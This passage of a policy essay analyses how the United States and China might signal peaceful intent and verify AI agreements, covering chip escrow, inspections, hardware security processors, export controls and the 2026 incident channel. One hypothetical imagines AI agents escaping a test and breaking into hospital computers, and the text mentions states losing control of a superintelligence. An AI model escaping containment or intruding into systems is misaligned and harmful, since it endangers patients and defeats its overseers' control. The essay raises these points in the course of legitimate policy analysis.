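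| Congressional control | Congress must be consulted before a first strike and hears sooner about covert action | A law that covers only fighting lasting over a week could miss a quick AI attack |
| Less secrecy about weapons | More members of Congress learn about secret AI-derived weapons | The change may suggest that such weapons are close |
| Escrow | The United States keeps many of its AI chips abroad, uses them remotely, and loses them if it breaks its promise | The loss may seem trivial to a country that AI has made rich, or it may seize the chips back |
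| Active shields | Weapons can fire only after an enemy attacks | Either side may try to fool the sensors, and ordinary weapons would remain |
| Automatic degradation | Key military data centres lose power if sensors detect an American first strike | A false alarm could cripple a country that had attacked no one |

Escrow comes closest to a good costly signal. The United States would lose little if it were peaceful, because it could go on using the chips, but it would lose them all if it were aggressive. For this to work, the host country would have to be willing and able to destroy the chips while the United States was at war.

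The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent for automatic punishment. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran was not complying, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint, and the sanctions returned in September 2025. Unlike Iran, however, a country with lasting AI dominance would be stronger than all the countries punishing it.

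These weaknesses would be fatal if China were certain that the United States was about to dominate it. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would probably be unsure whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States will get there first, and whether it would abuse its position. Suppose China gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. It then sees a 12.5% chance of being dominated. If American measures lowered only the last figure, to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 7.5%, enough to prevent an attack if China's threshold for attacking were 10%. Even measures that an aggressor could get round may therefore be useful in combination.

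Some Americans will see this as a concession to China. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be acting for its own benefit, because a preventive war would be terrible even if it won. It would give up only the ability to threaten another country's survival.

A could also offer to share technology with B. In Perry World House's collection, Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the ways to make peace more attractive than attacking. Sharing medical advances would be fairly safe, but sharing a frontier model would give a hostile B the capability A feared.

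### Why inspections get refused

If A promises to slow down, B needs some way to check. But an inspector who sees enough to catch A cheating may also see enough to help B attack A or catch up with it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where Saddam Hussein complained that UN weapons inspectors were spying for the United States. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence agencies had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his government.

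The trade-off is severe for AI. To find out whether a company has handed its research over to AI, an inspector might have to read its code, which may contain the training method that a rival most wants to copy. The inspector would also learn where the important chips are and how well guarded they are. B might therefore refuse an inspection even if it only wanted to protect its trade secrets or hide its weakness.

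Nuclear experts have worked on the same problem. In the 1990s, American, Russian and international specialists developed equipment that could measure the plutonium inside a sealed container and show the inspector only a green or red light. The inspector could check that the container held what its owner claimed without learning how to build the warhead.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose something similar for AI. Each AI chip would include a small security processor that could certify what the chip had done and limit what it could do next. For example, the processor might certify that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, while revealing nothing else about the model.

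China would not trust a security processor designed in America. Many people have suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, and a hidden flaw could be harder to find in a physical device than in a standard. Experts from both sides could design the processor together and justify every choice. Alternatively, each side could make its own processor and every device could contain both, locking if the two processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

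Inspectors would also need to monitor factories. In one proposed check, they would closely examine one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random. If a government slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 5,000 devices the chance would be over 99%, and with ten it would be 1%. The check would therefore probably expose preparations for a large secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but it would do little to prevent the theft of a finished model, for which one doctored device may be enough.

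Governments would also have to register or retire the many existing AI chips that lack such processors. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop. A verification system ready in 2030 will not help much if the dangerous runs happen in 2028, so the research is worth funding now, before anyone has agreed what to verify.

Vaynman and Volpe's idea of making military AI recognisable from outside is less ambitious. They would let a "cartel" of leading states and companies set the standards. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for products that met the standards and bar those that didn't from their markets. But if China were outside the cartel, it would probably see the standards as one more way to exclude its companies.

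### Locking up the model

Few people object to better security for model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. If spies, terrorists or criminals stole the file, they could use the model without paying to train it, and could remove many of its safeguards. A should protect the file whether or not B is hostile, and a peaceful B also benefits if terrorists can't steal it.

Guards and encryption may alarm B because they can hide A's progress as well as its model. A frightened B may also hope to keep up by stealing a copy, and if theft becomes impossible, sabotage may look more attractive. A can't reasonably leave its models unprotected to keep B calm, but it can protect them without hiding all its progress. It could secure the model files while announcing when large training runs begin, roughly how big they are and how the finished models perform in safety tests. B would then learn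 something about A's progress without getting the means to catch up.

### The argument over chip controls

Export controls slow a hostile B without B's cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, want the United States to withhold as much as possible from China, including chips, the machines that make them, software, rented computing power and skilled people. They consider China's hostile intentions clear and think the United States can do more about China's capabilities. By their reasoning, Country A should deny B these resources whenever B's disposition is hostile.

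They have a good case that denial could work for some time. The United States and its allies still dominate several essential steps in making advanced chips, and the article cites estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing these estimates.) A lead in computing power also gives American developers more room to be careful, if they choose to. Governments can reverse an embargo much more easily than a missile strike.

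Critics answer that controls encourage China to build the industry they are meant to hold back. Jensen Huang argued this for years as the head of Nvidia, which stood to gain from selling chips to China, but the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has given the argument some support. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a licence, as it tried to build its own supply. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, the controls are giving the US more time but reducing its future influence.

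Export controls also have gaps. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of public tender documents in which at least eleven Chinese entities had sought to rent restricted American chips through cloud services. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Closing gaps like this makes the controls more effective, but it also makes them look more like an attempt to keep China down permanently.

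Japan's experience in 1941 is the usual warning about cutting off a rival's supplies. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil supply, most of which was American. Japan's leaders had reserves for perhaps two years, and they chose to go to war before the oil ran out. The comparison with chips is imperfect. Japan was already fighting to conquer China, and its navy could not have moved without oil, while China's existing chips will keep working. China also has ways to respond short of war. In October 2025, soon after the United States extended its own restrictions to more companies, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which makers of chips and weapons need. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each side suspended its new rule for a year.

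If China is acting mainly out of fear, Washington could reduce the damage its chip controls do by saying what would end them. Controls with no stated end only give China a reason to build its own chips faster. Washington could offer to relax the controls if China allowed inspections of its largest training runs. The offer would also test China's intentions, provided that the United States opened its own runs to the same inspections.

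### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun with measures that require little of either side. When Xi visited Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

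An incident channel passes both tests for a protective measure. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents escapes from a test and breaks into Chinese hospital computers. China's leaders might mistake this for an attack, and American officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident and how to stop the agents. If China turned out to be hostile, the United States would have lost almost nothing by setting up the channel. But an attacker would also claim it was an accident, so the caller should be ready to share evidence, such as records of what the agents did.

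Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear in September which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Both sides also have to take each other's calls, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Specific duties would help. The United States and China could agree to give notice of very large training runs, much as a 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile.

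Before the two leaders met again in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue was also expected to cover methods of testing AI models. Discussing these methods would be useful even between enemies, since neither wants the other to lose control of a model. But some tests for dangerous abilities could also teach a rival how to produce those abilities.

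At the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent. He said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The agreement builds on a narrower one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. An outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or approved it without thinking, so for now the agreement reassures only a government that already trusts the other.

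*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug and warm words between the two leaders amid friction over chip restrictions that came out three days before they met. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A Chinese planner who believed in costly signals would have given the restrictions more weight than the hug.

American officials have also limited what the talks can become. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If that rules out any international body with inspectors, China would lose most of the ways it could convince the United States that it was keeping a promise.

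The United States and China had already signed a broader statement, the Bletchley Declaration, in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. It warned that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm and called for international cooperation on the risks. But it set up no inspections, so it gave the two countries no way to check on each other.

### Would China keep an agreement?

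Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any treaty limiting AI. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. China is also behind, so it would gain by catching up while everyone else slowed down. Compliance would also be harder to verify than with missiles, which inspectors can count, because the same AI model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email.

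Arms control history suggests that Moscow was much more likely to keep promises that others could check. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors enter bases and watch factory gates, and the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it by 1991. The inspections ended in 2001, and Russia later developed a missile that the United States said broke the treaty.

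Dodge and Hochberg think that nobody could verify compliance with an AI treaty. That is mostly true today for limits on algorithms or automated research, but less true for limits on very large data centres, which satellites can see. Their argument that China would join a treaty only for its own advantage is correct but proves little, since the United States would do the same. Both countries would gain from a treaty that prevented either from losing control of a superintelligence. China also has reason to doubt American promises, since the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

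Even if the United States expects China to cheat, it can compare how much it would lose under each agreement if China did. If China misused the incident channel, the United States could stop believing what it heard there. If China secretly broke a joint pause in training, the United States might lose months of its lead before it noticed, so it should not agree to a long pause until it can detect cheating much faster than that.
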